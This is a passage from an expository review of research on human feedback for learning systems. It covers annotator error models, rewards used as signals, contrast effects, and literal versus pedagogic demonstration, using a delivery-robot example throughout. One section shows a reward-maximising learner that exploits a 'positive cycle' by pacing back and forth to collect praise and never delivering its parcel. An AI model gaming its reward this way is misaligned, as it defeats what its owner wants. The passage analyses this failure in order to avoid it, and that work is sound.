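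The result can overturn a majority vote. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example that fits the courtyard if 20% of patches are grass. Two annotators label a patch grass and a third labels it paving. The first two mislabel paving as grass 40% and 30% of the time. The third correctly labels grass 90% of the time and paving 80% of the time. Multiplying the share of patches of each type by the probabilities of the three labels gives 0.00975 for grass and 0.0768 for paving, so the probability that the patch is paving is 89%.

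In simulations with three labels per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that the method recovered 88.7% of true labels, compared with 85.4% for majority voting. When people's error rates depended on the true category, the figures were 88.1% and 79.4%. GLAD, an extension described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), also estimates how difficult each item is, so it doesn't underrate an annotator who happened to get hard items.

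All of this assumes that annotators' errors are independent. According to *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025), that essentially means errors have to come from slips and inattention, not from biases related to the content. The mossy slabs violate this assumption because two of the three annotators make the same mistake, taking moss for grass. From the three annotators' agreement rates, the calculation above gives 98% accuracy for those two and 79% for the one who is always right. The method also assumes that every item has a single true answer. On two datasets of safety judgements, *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that the method treated legitimate minority opinions as incompetence.

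Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, adapt the idea to ordinary chatbot users, who choose their own questions and so can't take a test or repeat a task. The company shows each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful people prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, a user who picks it 70% of the time counts as fully attentive, one at 50% as clicking at random, and one at 60% as halfway between. The company has to get the 70% figure from another source, and a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style will look inattentive.

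### What one comparison is worth

Accuracy can be converted into information. If two routes are equally likely to be the better one, the learner starts with one bit of uncertainty. An answer from someone who is right with probability p, whichever route is better, provides

information = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the *binary entropy*, the uncertainty that remains after the answer.

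| Accuracy | Bits per comparison | Comparisons per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | – |
| 65% | 0.07 | 15 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 2 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Raising accuracy from 65% to 75% nearly triples the information in each answer, and so does raising it from 75% to 90%. Training that achieved either could in principle reduce the number of comparisons needed by almost two thirds. But the formula assumes a known error rate. A person who is always wrong also provides a full bit per answer, but only if the learner reverses the answers. An ordinary preference learner would treat those answers as correct and learn the opposite of what the person wants.

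Passonneau and Carpenter used the same kind of calculation to compare trained and untrained annotators who identified which sense of a word a sentence used. The trained annotators were students who had practised on 50 sentences for each word, and the untrained ones were online workers. For the four words they compared this way, the students' labels carried no more information than the online workers' labels. However, the online workers had to have a 98% approval rating and 20,000 completed tasks, so careful selection may have made up for their lack of training.

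### Close calls

The bits in the table measure how well an answer identifies the better route. A reward learner must also estimate how much better that route is, and comparisons between closely matched routes give the most information about this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an owner picks the better route 98.2% of the time when the gap is 4 points and 99.3% when it is 5, so it would take many answers to tell those gaps apart. Between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1, the probability rises from 50% to 73%. The *Fisher information*, a standard measure of how much an answer reveals about the gap, is P(1 − P) here, where P is the probability of picking the better route. It is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.10 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4.

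People are least reliable on close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on choices that people had marked "much better", because their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent when repeated.

The inconsistency does no harm if it is random in the way the model assumes, because the learner infers the size of the gap from how often the owner wavers. Systematic habits are more damaging. Suppose the owner favours the clip on the left as if it were worth one extra point. At a gap of 4, the owner's chance of choosing the better clip changes from 98% to 95% or 99%, depending on which side that clip is on. At a gap of 0, the owner chooses the left clip 73% of the time instead of 50%, and unless the clips swap sides at random, the learner infers a difference that doesn't exist.

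A learner can be unsure which option in a pair a person prefers even when the person finds the choice easy. When the robot was unsure whether its owner cared about the lawn or only about speed, it estimated a 57% chance that the owner would choose the path over the shortcut, although an owner who wanted to protect the lawn would choose the path 88% of the time. Questions like this are ideal, but they run out as the learner's estimate approaches the owner's real preferences, because the pairs it is still unsure about are increasingly those that the owner finds hard too. Accuracy on obvious pairs is therefore a poor guide to how useful an annotator will be late in training, and a good test would report accuracy on easy and hard pairs separately.

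### Measuring through the learner

The most relevant measures look at what the learner has learned. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, define two of them:

teaching efficacy = situations in the task that the robot handles correctly / all situations in the task

teaching efficiency = teaching efficacy / number of demonstrations

In one experiment, people guided a robot arm through a small maze, and the researchers then tested the robot from 140 starting points. If three demonstrations enabled the robot to succeed from 105 of them, the efficacy would be 0.75 and the efficiency 0.25.

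Tracking efficacy after each demonstration also helps diagnose what went wrong. If efficacy drops, the demonstration was probably incorrect. If it barely changes, the demonstration may have repeated what the robot already knew, which suggests that the teacher underestimates the robot. A teacher who stops while the robot still fails in some situations overestimates it.

Efficiency can reward stopping too early. A teacher who covers half the task with one demonstration scores 0.5, while a teacher who uses four demonstrations to cover the whole task scores 0.25, even though only the second teacher's robot is ready for use. Efficacy ignores what the robot does outside the task. That makes sense for a maze but less so for a delivery robot that might drive into the street.

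Some learners are harder to teach than others, whoever the teacher is. The teaching risk defined by Haug and colleagues measures one reason for this. Suppose the owner's reward function gives grass a weight of 0.8 and distance a weight of 0.6, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. If the robot can't detect grass, the teaching risk is 0.8, and with a grass sensor it is 0. Comparing two owners would be unfair if only one of them taught a robot with the sensor. Calculating the risk requires the true weights, which researchers can assign in an experiment but a real owner can't supply. Cross-entropy is a separate measure, used for conformance, and it is low when the learner's preference model gave a high probability to the choices people made.

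The most direct test is to train a fresh copy of the same learner on an equal amount of each person's feedback and compare the results. This measures the combined effect of good judgement, well-chosen examples and fit with the learner. A single training run can go well by chance, so each person's feedback needs several runs. The ranking of teachers may also change with a different learner. The test is impractical for a large language model, because developers pool comparisons from many people and one person's few hundred may make no visible difference.

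### Watching how annotators read

Some researchers measure how people reach their judgements. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 online workers compared pairs of chatbot answers on a screen that blurred all the text except where the mouse pointed. Three workers judged each of the 1,000 pairs, and they agreed little (alpha = 0.25). They often left the ends of answers unread, especially in the answers they rejected.

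Annotators were more likely to agree with others if they returned to a section after leaving it, and less likely if they went back and forth between the two answers. Pairs who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for pairs who agreed. The share of words they read made no significant difference to agreement.

Training annotators to reread would be premature. The study links reading habits to agreement, which can be high when everyone is wrong, and it didn't test whether any habit improves a learner. People may just go back and forth when a pair is difficult. Once annotators know that the company rewards rereading, they can move the mouse over the text again without thinking about what it says.

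### What a convincing training study needs

Suppose the robot company wants to know whether a two-hour course makes owners better teachers. It could randomly assign 200 new owners to either the course or two hours of practice with the robot. The comparison group needs practice because people may improve simply by using the robot. All 200 would then teach the same task without course materials. They would also share the same goal, such as protecting the lawn unless the detour exceeds 50 metres, so that the results are comparable. The company would train a fresh copy of the same learner on each owner's feedback. The main result would be how well the robots meet the goal in courtyards they haven't seen. The accuracy and consistency of the feedback would help explain a difference between the groups, but they couldn't replace this test of the robots.

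The company would test retention by bringing everyone back a month later to teach again without a refresher. It would test transfer by giving them a new task and then a different learning algorithm. Changing the algorithm is the harder test, because some good advice applies to only one kind of learner. An owner who learned to keep praising the fixed-value learner for taking the paved path might need to unlearn that habit with a learner that treats praise as relative.

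## How untrained people reward, punish and rate learners

A robot company would want to know what owners do wrong without training before paying for a course. Untrained people often choose poor examples and demonstrations, but their rewards and ratings show most clearly what they expect from a learner. Researchers can compare each reward a person gives with the one a particular algorithm needed. In most of the experiments below, people taught a simulated dog or robot after reading only the rules of the task.

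### Rewards given in advance

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie tried actions such as picking up the flour or using the spoon on the bowl, and participants could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any time. They could also click on an object to show what the reward was about. The instructions described these rewards as feedback. The algorithm credited each reward to what Sophie had just done and ignored the clicked object.

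Many participants used the messages to tell Sophie what to do next. Of the 18 people, 15 rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray on the shelf while Sophie stood facing it. An empty bowl on a shelf isn't an achievement, so this reward makes sense only as a hint to pick the bowl up. Such hints can teach the wrong thing. If the delivery robot pauses on the lawn, facing the path, and the owner presses "good" to urge it on, the algorithm records that stopping on the lawn was good.

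Participants also praised more than they criticised, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most did so even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing badly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they stopped criticising because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it.

Some of this behaviour changed with experience. The team expected people to give less feedback as they got used to the task, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session. In interviews, people said they gave more once they realised it was helping. Many also stopped clicking on objects after noticing it made no difference. All but one of the 18 taught Sophie to bake the cake, so their habits didn't prevent learning. Without a comparison group, the study can't show how much the habits slowed learning down.

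### Reward as communication

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested two explanations of what people are doing when they reward a learner. According to the *reinforcement* hypothesis, a reward is an incentive. An owner gives a dog a biscuit for going into the house, and the dog goes in again because it wants another. According to the *communication* hypothesis, the biscuit is a message that going in was right, and the owner expects the dog to work out the intended behaviour from such messages.

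Each hypothesis suits a different learner. A *reward-maximising learner* looks for the behaviour that brings the most reward over time, which is the standard approach in reinforcement learning. An *action-signalling learner* uses Bayes' rule to infer which behaviour the teacher most likely has in mind, given the praise and criticism so far. Both learn the same thing from the same feedback if the task is a single choice, such as which lever to press, but they can reach opposite conclusions if the task has several steps.

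Suppose the delivery robot has to cover four stretches of path to reach the door, where the trip ends. The owner gives 1 point for every stretch forward and takes away half a point for every stretch back. A direct trip earns 4 points. A robot that stops one stretch short of the door has 3 points, and it gains another half point each time it goes back a stretch and forward again. After three rounds it has 4.5 points, more than it would have earned by delivering the parcel, and it can keep repeating the loop for more. This is a *positive cycle*, a series of moves that returns the learner to where it started with a net gain.

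Reward-maximising learners usually value later rewards less, by a factor called the discount rate, γ. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% of its size and a reward two steps later for 81%. One stretch from the door, the robot can go in for 1 point, or it can go back and forth indefinitely for

(−0.5 + 0.9 × 1) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.4 / 0.19 ≈ 2.1 points

so it never delivers the parcel. An action-signalling learner would conclude from the same feedback that going forward is right and going back is wrong, and would go through the door.

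The owner could break the cycle by blaming each step back as strongly as they praise each step forward, or by giving more than 2.1 points for reaching the door. Making the robot more short-sighted, by lowering its discount factor γ, would also work. With γ below about 0.82, going in is worth more than pacing, and with γ at 0 the robot only compares 1 point for going forward with minus half a point for going back.

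### Teaching virtual dogs

Ho and colleagues looked for positive cycles in the feedback people gave to a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to walk from the bottom left corner up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right, avoiding a garden that covered the other four tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs make a single move. They responded on a scale with five marked points: a mild electric shock (−1), scolding (−0.5), nothing (0), praise (0.5) and treats (1). The researchers then combined each person's responses to calculate what a dog would earn on any route.

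Feedback from 36 of the 39 people gave the dog a net reward for at least one loop. Participants may have thought a scolding hurts a dog more than praise pleases it, so the researchers asked them which mixtures of the two a dog would accept, and counted a loop through the garden only if the person's own answers made it worthwhile. In the longest loop, the dog takes three steps along the path, two through the garden and one back to the start. A teacher who praises the four correct moves (including leaving the garden) and scolds the two wrong ones gives the dog 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 point per lap. The actual average was 1.2 points.

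People fell into two main groups. Fifteen praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 judged the tile the dog stepped onto, so they praised any step along the path, even one away from the house. Neither hypothesis predicted this second pattern, which lets a dog earn praise for walking in either direction along the path. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the experiment, found only one participant whose feedback suited a reward-maximising learner.

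The wording of the scale made no detectable difference to how many people produced a positive cycle. When Ho and colleagues gave 40 people a scale with only physical rewards and punishments, such as a rub or a tap, 36 produced one. With a scale of only praise and scolding, 35 of 40 did.

These people judged isolated moves, but a teacher might withdraw the extra praise as a dog improves. To test this, the researchers had 37 people teach one dog that was programmed to improve whatever they did. After two perfect days, the dog still collected an average of 0.67 points when it walked the long loop. In a repeat with 41 people and seven perfect days, the total was no longer reliably above zero, although people still praised correct steps along the way. Praise therefore fades slowly, and a dog that actually maximised reward might never reach the perfect days that make it fade.

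The last three experiments used dogs that actually learned. In each, 180 people taught one of six algorithms over ten game days. People taught the whole task to the two action-signalling learners. The other four algorithms, which maximised reward, learned to stay on the path but mostly failed to learn to enter the house, and those better at maximising reward tended to do worse. The pattern was the same when the pupil was a virtual four-year-old child.

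The researchers had told participants that a bonus depended on how well the pupil did. Even so, participants did not cut their praise for intermediate steps more when the pupil was exploiting that praise than when it was not. In one experiment, they gave more praise to the pupils that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

All six algorithms learned the task from a simulated teacher that punished entering the garden or walking backwards and gave a large reward only for reaching the house. But nobody had told the participants how their dog learned, so the experiments show what people assume about a learner but not how they would teach after an explanation.

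### Which learners people teach best

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, varied the learner to find out which assumptions people make. They asked 791 online workers to each train three virtual dogs, one after another. Four tiles lay in a row with a door at the right-hand end, and each dog had to learn to walk right from every tile.

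The task was difficult because the dog started on the tile next to the door and returned to that tile whenever it went through, so a dog rewarded for going through the door would never visit the other three tiles. Counterintuitively, the best teacher first discourages the dog from going through the door or rewards it for walking away. When the dog reaches the far end, the teacher teaches it to go right at each tile on the way back. This takes 11 steps on average, and participants had up to 40.

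The display above the tiles showed each dog's current value for each move. For half of the groups, it also showed in real time how the feedback a person was about to give would change those values.

| Learner | Dogs trained successfully, with preview | Without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, γ = 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Reward-maximising, γ = 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Reward-maximising, γ = 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
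| Reward-maximising, γ = 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Action-signalling, adds up rewards | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Action-signalling, averages rewards | 26.7% | 26.3% |

People did best with the dog that cared only about the latest reward, but they still failed about half the time. When they succeeded, they took roughly 21 to 25 steps. The preview had no significant effect on the success rate and slightly reduced the number of steps in successful sessions. Every participant could see the dog's current values, so the experiment measured the benefit of adding the preview but not the benefit of seeing the values.

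The comparison with the best teacher is somewhat unfair. The researchers excluded 203 of the 2,247 dogs for learning in fewer than the optimal 11 steps, which the researchers attributed mostly to luck. But 11 is an average, so a perfect teacher would sometimes finish faster too. Excluding these dogs lowers people's success rate and raises their average number of steps.

The action-signalling dogs did poorly here, although people had taught such learners easily in the experiments by Ho and colleagues, probably because this task requires the teacher to undo an earlier lesson. Suppose a person gives a dog two rewards of +1 for going left and then one punishment of −1. A learner that adds up rewards still values going left at +1, and one that averages them values it at +0.33. The reward-maximising dogs had a learning rate of 0.9, so each new result replaces 90% of the old value. With γ at 0,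 their value for going left is already −0.8 after the one punishment.

Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a learner to be predictable and to respond immediately. They support this with a proof that a perfect teacher could teach all the learners in their study equally fast, so that any differences must come from the human teachers. But the proof allows rewards of any size, while participants could only give rewards between −1 and +1. With that limit, a learner that keeps giving weight to old rewards could be harder for anyone to teach.

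Participants adapted as the lesson went on. The researchers shuffled the order of the feedback each person had given for a particular move and replayed it to simulated dogs, and none of the dogs learned the task. The timing of people's feedback was therefore useful, even though their teaching was inefficient overall.

### Praise that depends on what the learner usually does

The fading praise discussed earlier could mean that people judge a robot against its usual behaviour, or just that they get tired. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* reports a more direct test of the first explanation, checking whether people's feedback on the same move depended on how the learner had behaved before. Online workers taught a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. They learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and it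 behaved accordingly in the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green tiles but wasn't the shortest.

On a scale from −50 to 50, the first step of this route got an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. The move was identical, but people praised it as an improvement or criticised it as a disappointment. (The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant.)

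The paper treats this as sensible teaching and proposes a formula for it, the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The COACH algorithm interprets feedback as an action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the value of what the learner usually does there. Suppose the paved path is worth 3 points to the robot's owner, a long detour 2 and the lawn shortcut 1. If the robot usually crosses the lawn, the detour has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1 and deserves praise. If it usually takes the path, the detour has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1 and deserves criticism. Once the robot always takes the path, the path's advantage is zero, so silence is the correct feedback.

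### Contrast effects in ratings

People may also judge a learner against another one they have just seen. *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment* (Ramesh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested this in six trials of 150 online workers each. Participants watched two videos of a program playing an Atari game and rated each performance from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("excellent"). The second video showed a moderately good player, and the first showed a beginner, an expert or another moderately good player. The researchers used the ratings a moderately good player received when it came first as the baseline.

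In all three games, people rated the moderate player higher than the baseline after watching a beginner and lower after watching an expert. The moderate player's position in the viewing order can't explain this, since the ratings moved in opposite directions depending on the first video. This is a *contrast effect*, which psychologists have also found in the marking of essays and the judging of Olympic sports. The final comparisons included only about 100 to 115 people per game, because the researchers removed those who had failed questions about the task.

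The other three trials used Pong, a simple tennis game. Showing the score didn't remove the effect, although the drop after an expert was no longer statistically significant. When the player in the second video was close to expert level, the effect was not significant, perhaps because people could hardly tell that player from the expert.

To estimate the harm to a learner, Ramesh and colleagues simulated trainers who became stricter as a game-playing program improved, multiplying the game's true rewards by a factor that shrank whenever the program set a new record. In the game Breakout, the final score fell from 24.2 to between 0.3 and 4.4, depending on how sharply the factor shrank. The paper reports losses of up to 98%. But when the trainer became moderately stricter just once, halfway through, the programs did at least as well as with the true rewards in all four games, and their score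 doubled in Beam Rider.

The researchers chose these patterns rather than fitting them to people's ratings, so the 98% describes a possible trainer, not a typical one. The videos also showed players at widely separated skill levels, and a learner that improves gradually might produce much weaker contrasts.

A contrast effect and praise for improvement can produce the same ratings, and whether those ratings are useful depends on what the designer asked for. Rating a robot more strictly as it improves is useful to an algorithm designed for feedback relative to current behaviour. If the scale is supposed to mean the same thing all day, as when an annotator rates hundreds of unrelated answers, a shift in strictness is an error that depends on the order in which the answers arrive.

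### Knowing that one is teaching

People might give better feedback if they know that something learns from it, or they might relax once the learner seems competent. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) tested this with students who gave positive or negative feedback to a program playing Tetris. The program used TAMER, which treats feedback as a fixed value of each action. Of the students in the analysis, 27 knew they were teaching the program and 30 believed they were critiquing a recording.

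The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their programs learned to play about equally well. The researchers calculated *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses explain the data. For both frequency and performance, the hypothesis of no difference explained the data more than four times as well as the alternative. This is moderate evidence that the role made no difference, and stronger evidence than a non-significant result alone.

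In a second experiment, the program deliberately played worse when a student's feedback became less frequent. Across all participants, this did not significantly increase feedback, and the programs learned less than those that always played as well as they could. The deliberately worse play may have led the few students who had trained their program well to give feedback more often (p < 0.1), but there was no sign that their programs learned better. More feedback is therefore not enough if it is about moves that a good player would never consider.

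People change their behaviour when they know that their own choices will train a learner. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6. The researchers told some of them that their responses would train an AI they would encounter in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon as a reminder.

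Among the 213 people in the first analysis, those training the AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did. A second experiment, with 339 recruits, added a group training an AI that would face only other people. This group also rejected more low offers than the control group and did not differ significantly from people who expected to face the AI themselves. Participants received only 5% of the outcome of one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a low offer could cost them at most 15 cents. The researchers also did not explain how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess what their rejections would teach it.

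Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments with the same pattern. People who had trained an AI also kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, after the researchers told them that their responses would no longer train anything. The researchers interpret this as a new habit. But in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), an article from the team's university, WashU, Kool allows that participants may not have been thinking about the AI's future at all, and that the experiment may just have brought out a natural dislike of unfair offers.

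*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) gives some support to that reading. Some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their proposals. Accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them, but they still rejected unfair offers. The authors conclude that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train an AI.

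The Tetris and ultimatum-game results are compatible. Both groups of Tetris players were already commenting on someone else's moves, so being told that they were teaching added little. The ultimatum-game players were making their own choices, and being told about the AI gave those choices a second purpose. A learner that treats these choices as normal behavior will overestimate how often people reject low offers. But the altered choices may be better data if the aim is an AI that behaves as people think it should.

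### Habits that a course or a better learner could address

The habits in these experiments bias feedback in a predictable direction. More data won't remove this bias as it would random errors, but a designer can plan for it. For each habit, the company could try to change either the owner's behavior or the algorithm.

| Habit | What a course could teach | What a different learner could do |
|---|---|---|
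| Praising every step forward | Blame steps back equally and save a large reward for the finish | Read praise as a sign that the step was right |
| Rewarding before the action | Wait until the robot has acted | Accept hints through a separate control |
| Praising improvement, not quality | Apply one fixed standard | Read feedback relative to current behaviour |
| Rating against the previous item | Look at a reference example before rating | Estimate the shift and correct for it |
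| Choosing differently to influence an AI | Learn whether the AI needs typical or ideal choices | Model the person's wish to influence it |

Changing the algorithm is attractive when people's natural feedback already contains the right information. For example, people praise improvement, and a course that trained them not to would make them worse teachers for COACH. The case for training is stronger with contrast effects. Ramesh and colleagues cite research from other fields in which awareness and experience weakened these effects, but they did not test this with people who train machines.

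Either changing the learner or training the teacher could address positive cycles. An action-signalling learner avoids them, but it did poorly when teachers had to reverse a lesson, so replacing the algorithm can create new problems. The teaching pattern that worked with all six learners in the dog experiments is simple enough to explain in a few minutes, but owners are unlikely to discover it through practice alone. Sophie's teachers did stop using a button that had no effect, but people whose dogs paced up and down the path for ten game days kept rewarding them for it.

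## When a skilled teacher misleads the learner

People communicate through demonstrations as well as through rewards. An owner who wants the robot to notice the paved path may hint at this by steering it along the path for longer than the trip requires. A learning algorithm may miss the hint and infer that the owner simply prefers the longer route, or it may infer a hint from a route that the owner chose without thinking. Experts can also mislead a learner by performing too well. If the owner never strays onto the lawn, the robot gets no example of how to get off it.

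### Showing and doing

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) studied how people change their behaviour when they teach. In the experiment, 60 online workers moved across a grid to a yellow tile worth 10 points. White tiles didn't affect the score. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe, with no effect on the score, or dangerous, in which case they deducted 2 points. This made 2³ = 8 possible reward functions, and all participants first learned each of them by trial and error.

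The researchers then told everyone which colours were safe. One group (Do) only had to collect points. The other group (Show) also collected points, but knew that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would count towards their own bonus.

The final analysis included 58 people. On average, the Show group revisited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the Do group. The Show group also stepped on a wider mix of colours. If orange and purple were both safe, someone in the Do group would cross whichever was on the way, while someone in the Show group might cross both and loop back over the boundary between them. Safe tiles carried no penalty, so these detours didn't lose points, and the two groups won about the same number. Owners who lose time with every extra metre might make fewer detours.

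A standard algorithm for inferring reward functions learned more accurately from the Show group, even though it assumes that people are only doing the task. Someone who was only collecting points would avoid a dangerous tile, so the algorithm correctly treats every needless step on orange as more evidence that orange is safe. But if an owner drove onto the lawn to show the robot what not to do, the algorithm would wrongly infer that driving on the lawn is acceptable.

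Telling the learner that it is being taught could also help. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) tested this with people who watched the routes from the coloured-tile experiment and judged which colours were safe. Watching someone from the Show group raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of 1.5. Being told that the demonstrator was communicating, whether or not that was true, raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14, but it increased people's confidence about as much as watching the Show group did.

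### Literal and pedagogic robots

A robot can be wrong about whether its owner is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare the two ways this can happen, using four roles:

- The *literal human* just tries to do the task well.
- The *literal robot* infers the goal on the assumption that the human is literal.
- The *pedagogic human* chooses demonstrations that will inform a literal robot.
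- The *pedagogic robot* infers the goal on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

In one example, a robot knows that walking on pavement is fine and watches a person to find out whether grass is fine too. If grass is forbidden, a literal human and a pedagogic human both keep to the pavement. If grass is allowed, the literal human has no reason to prefer either surface and picks the grass half the time, while the pedagogic human always picks it to show the robot that grass is allowed.

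Suppose the robot starts out thinking that grass is equally likely to be forbidden or allowed, and then sees the person on the pavement. A literal human takes the pavement with probability 1 if grass is forbidden and 1/2 if it is allowed, so the literal robot puts the probability that grass is forbidden at 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. A pedagogic human would never take the pavement if grass were allowed, so the pedagogic robot becomes certain that grass is forbidden. That certainty is unjustified if the human is actually literal, while the literal robot's estimate of 2/3 is too low if the human is pedagogic.

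To measure the effect of these errors, suppose that on its next trip the robot can take a path for 0 points or cross a lawn, which gains 3 points if grass is allowed and loses 1 if it is forbidden. The literal robot always crosses, because even after it sees the person on the pavement, its expected gain from crossing is 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 1/3 of a point. The pedagogic robot crosses only if it saw the person on the grass.

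| Human | Robot | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 1.5 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 1 |
| Literal | Literal | 1 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.75 |

The last pair does worst because half of the literal humans who allow grass happen to choose the pavement, and the robot then misses the shortcut.

Milli and Dragan prove that no task can reverse this order, as long as the human and the robot share the same payoff. If U is the payoff, H the human and R the robot, and the subscripts stand for pedagogic and literal, then

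U(H_P, R_P) ≥ U(H_P, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_L) ≥ U(H_L, R_P)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. The pedagogic robot is the best possible partner for a pedagogic human, so swapping it for a literal robot can't raise the payoff.
2. The pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does, because that is the robot they are trying to inform.
3. The literal robot is the best possible partner for a literal human, so swapping it for a pedagogic robot can't raise the payoff.

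The second step only requires the pedagogic human to improve on the literal one, not to teach perfectly. Owners who learn to give more informative demonstrations therefore help a literal robot without any change to its software.

The ranking doesn't show which robot a company should build if some of its customers teach and others don't. In the lawn example, the pedagogic robot does better on average when more than a third of customers teach, but that calculation assumes teachers behave exactly as the robot's model predicts.

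### The literal robot with real teachers

Milli and Dragan then gave both robots the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment and had them guess which of the eight reward functions was true. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching.

But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with the people who were teaching, which contradicts the first step of the proof. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the literal robot is better with teachers, but it does suggest that the pedagogic robot's built-in assumption that people are teaching didn't help it.

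Earlier research had fitted the settings of the pedagogic robot's model of people to human demonstrations, and the robot performed best when simulated teachers followed that model exactly. One explanation for its failure with real people is that some of the teaching group weren't really teaching. The pedagogic model described 70% of that group better than the literal model did, while the literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task.

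In a simulation where only 70% of teachers followed the pedagogic model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But at 90% it would still have beaten the literal robot, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

Milli and Dragan also tried to fix the pedagogic robot by giving it a model in which people act pedagogically at some moments and literally at others. This model predicted people's moves far better than a purely pedagogic or purely literal model, but the robot's guesses about the reward function did not improve.

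### Why better predictions can lead to worse inferences

To infer a goal, a robot compares how likely the same behaviour would be under each possible goal. A model can become better at predicting behaviour, for instance by allowing for everyone wandering a little, without making that comparison any more accurate. It can even make the comparison worse. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small numerical example, which can be told as a story about nine robot owners:

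| Route demonstrated | Owners who don't mind the grass | Owners who protect the lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Across the lawn | 2 | 0 |
| Short path | 1 | 2 |
| Long path | 0 | 4 |

Suppose one model predicts that lawn-protecting owners take the short path a third of the time, which is exactly how often they took it, and another predicts two thirds. The models agree about everyone else. The first model is more accurate, but it predicts that both kinds of owner take the short path equally often. A robot that uses it therefore can't distinguish them when it observes the short path, and assigns each kind a probability of 1/2. A robot that uses the second model assigns a probability of 2/3 to the owner being lawn-protecting.

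The lawn and the long path identify the owner under either model, so only the three short-path trips matter. Multiplying the probabilities that each robot gives to the owner's true type produces 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125 for the first model and 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.148 for the second, so the second model scores higher even though it is the worse predictor.

The second model does better by luck, because its mistake happens to offset another one. The robot treats the two kinds of owner as equally common, when lawn protectors are twice as common. If the robot used the true proportions, the first model would also give 2/3. Still, a company that replaces its model of owners should check whether the robot infers their goals more accurately, because better predictions of their routes don't guarantee it.

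When people teach by demonstration, training them to teach is safer than designing the learner to assume that they are teaching. Doing both could be better still, but only if people reliably teach in the way the learner assumes.

### Options the person didn't have

A robot can also misread a demonstration because it is wrong about what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging, not noticing that the shop also has a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

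The same thing can happen in the courtyard. Suppose building work has closed the path, so the owner steers the robot across the lawn, but the robot doesn't know about the closure. As before, it considers two kinds of owner equally likely: one who protects the lawn and would choose the shortcut 12% of the time, and one who cares only about speed and would choose it 73% of the time. The robot lowers its probability that the owner protects the lawn from 50% to 14%. It should have stayed at 50%, because either kind of owner would have taken the only available route.

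Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in four grid worlds with patches of lava. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration available, but the robot was wrong about which ones were available. They measured how many fewer points this robot scored than one with the correct set of options.

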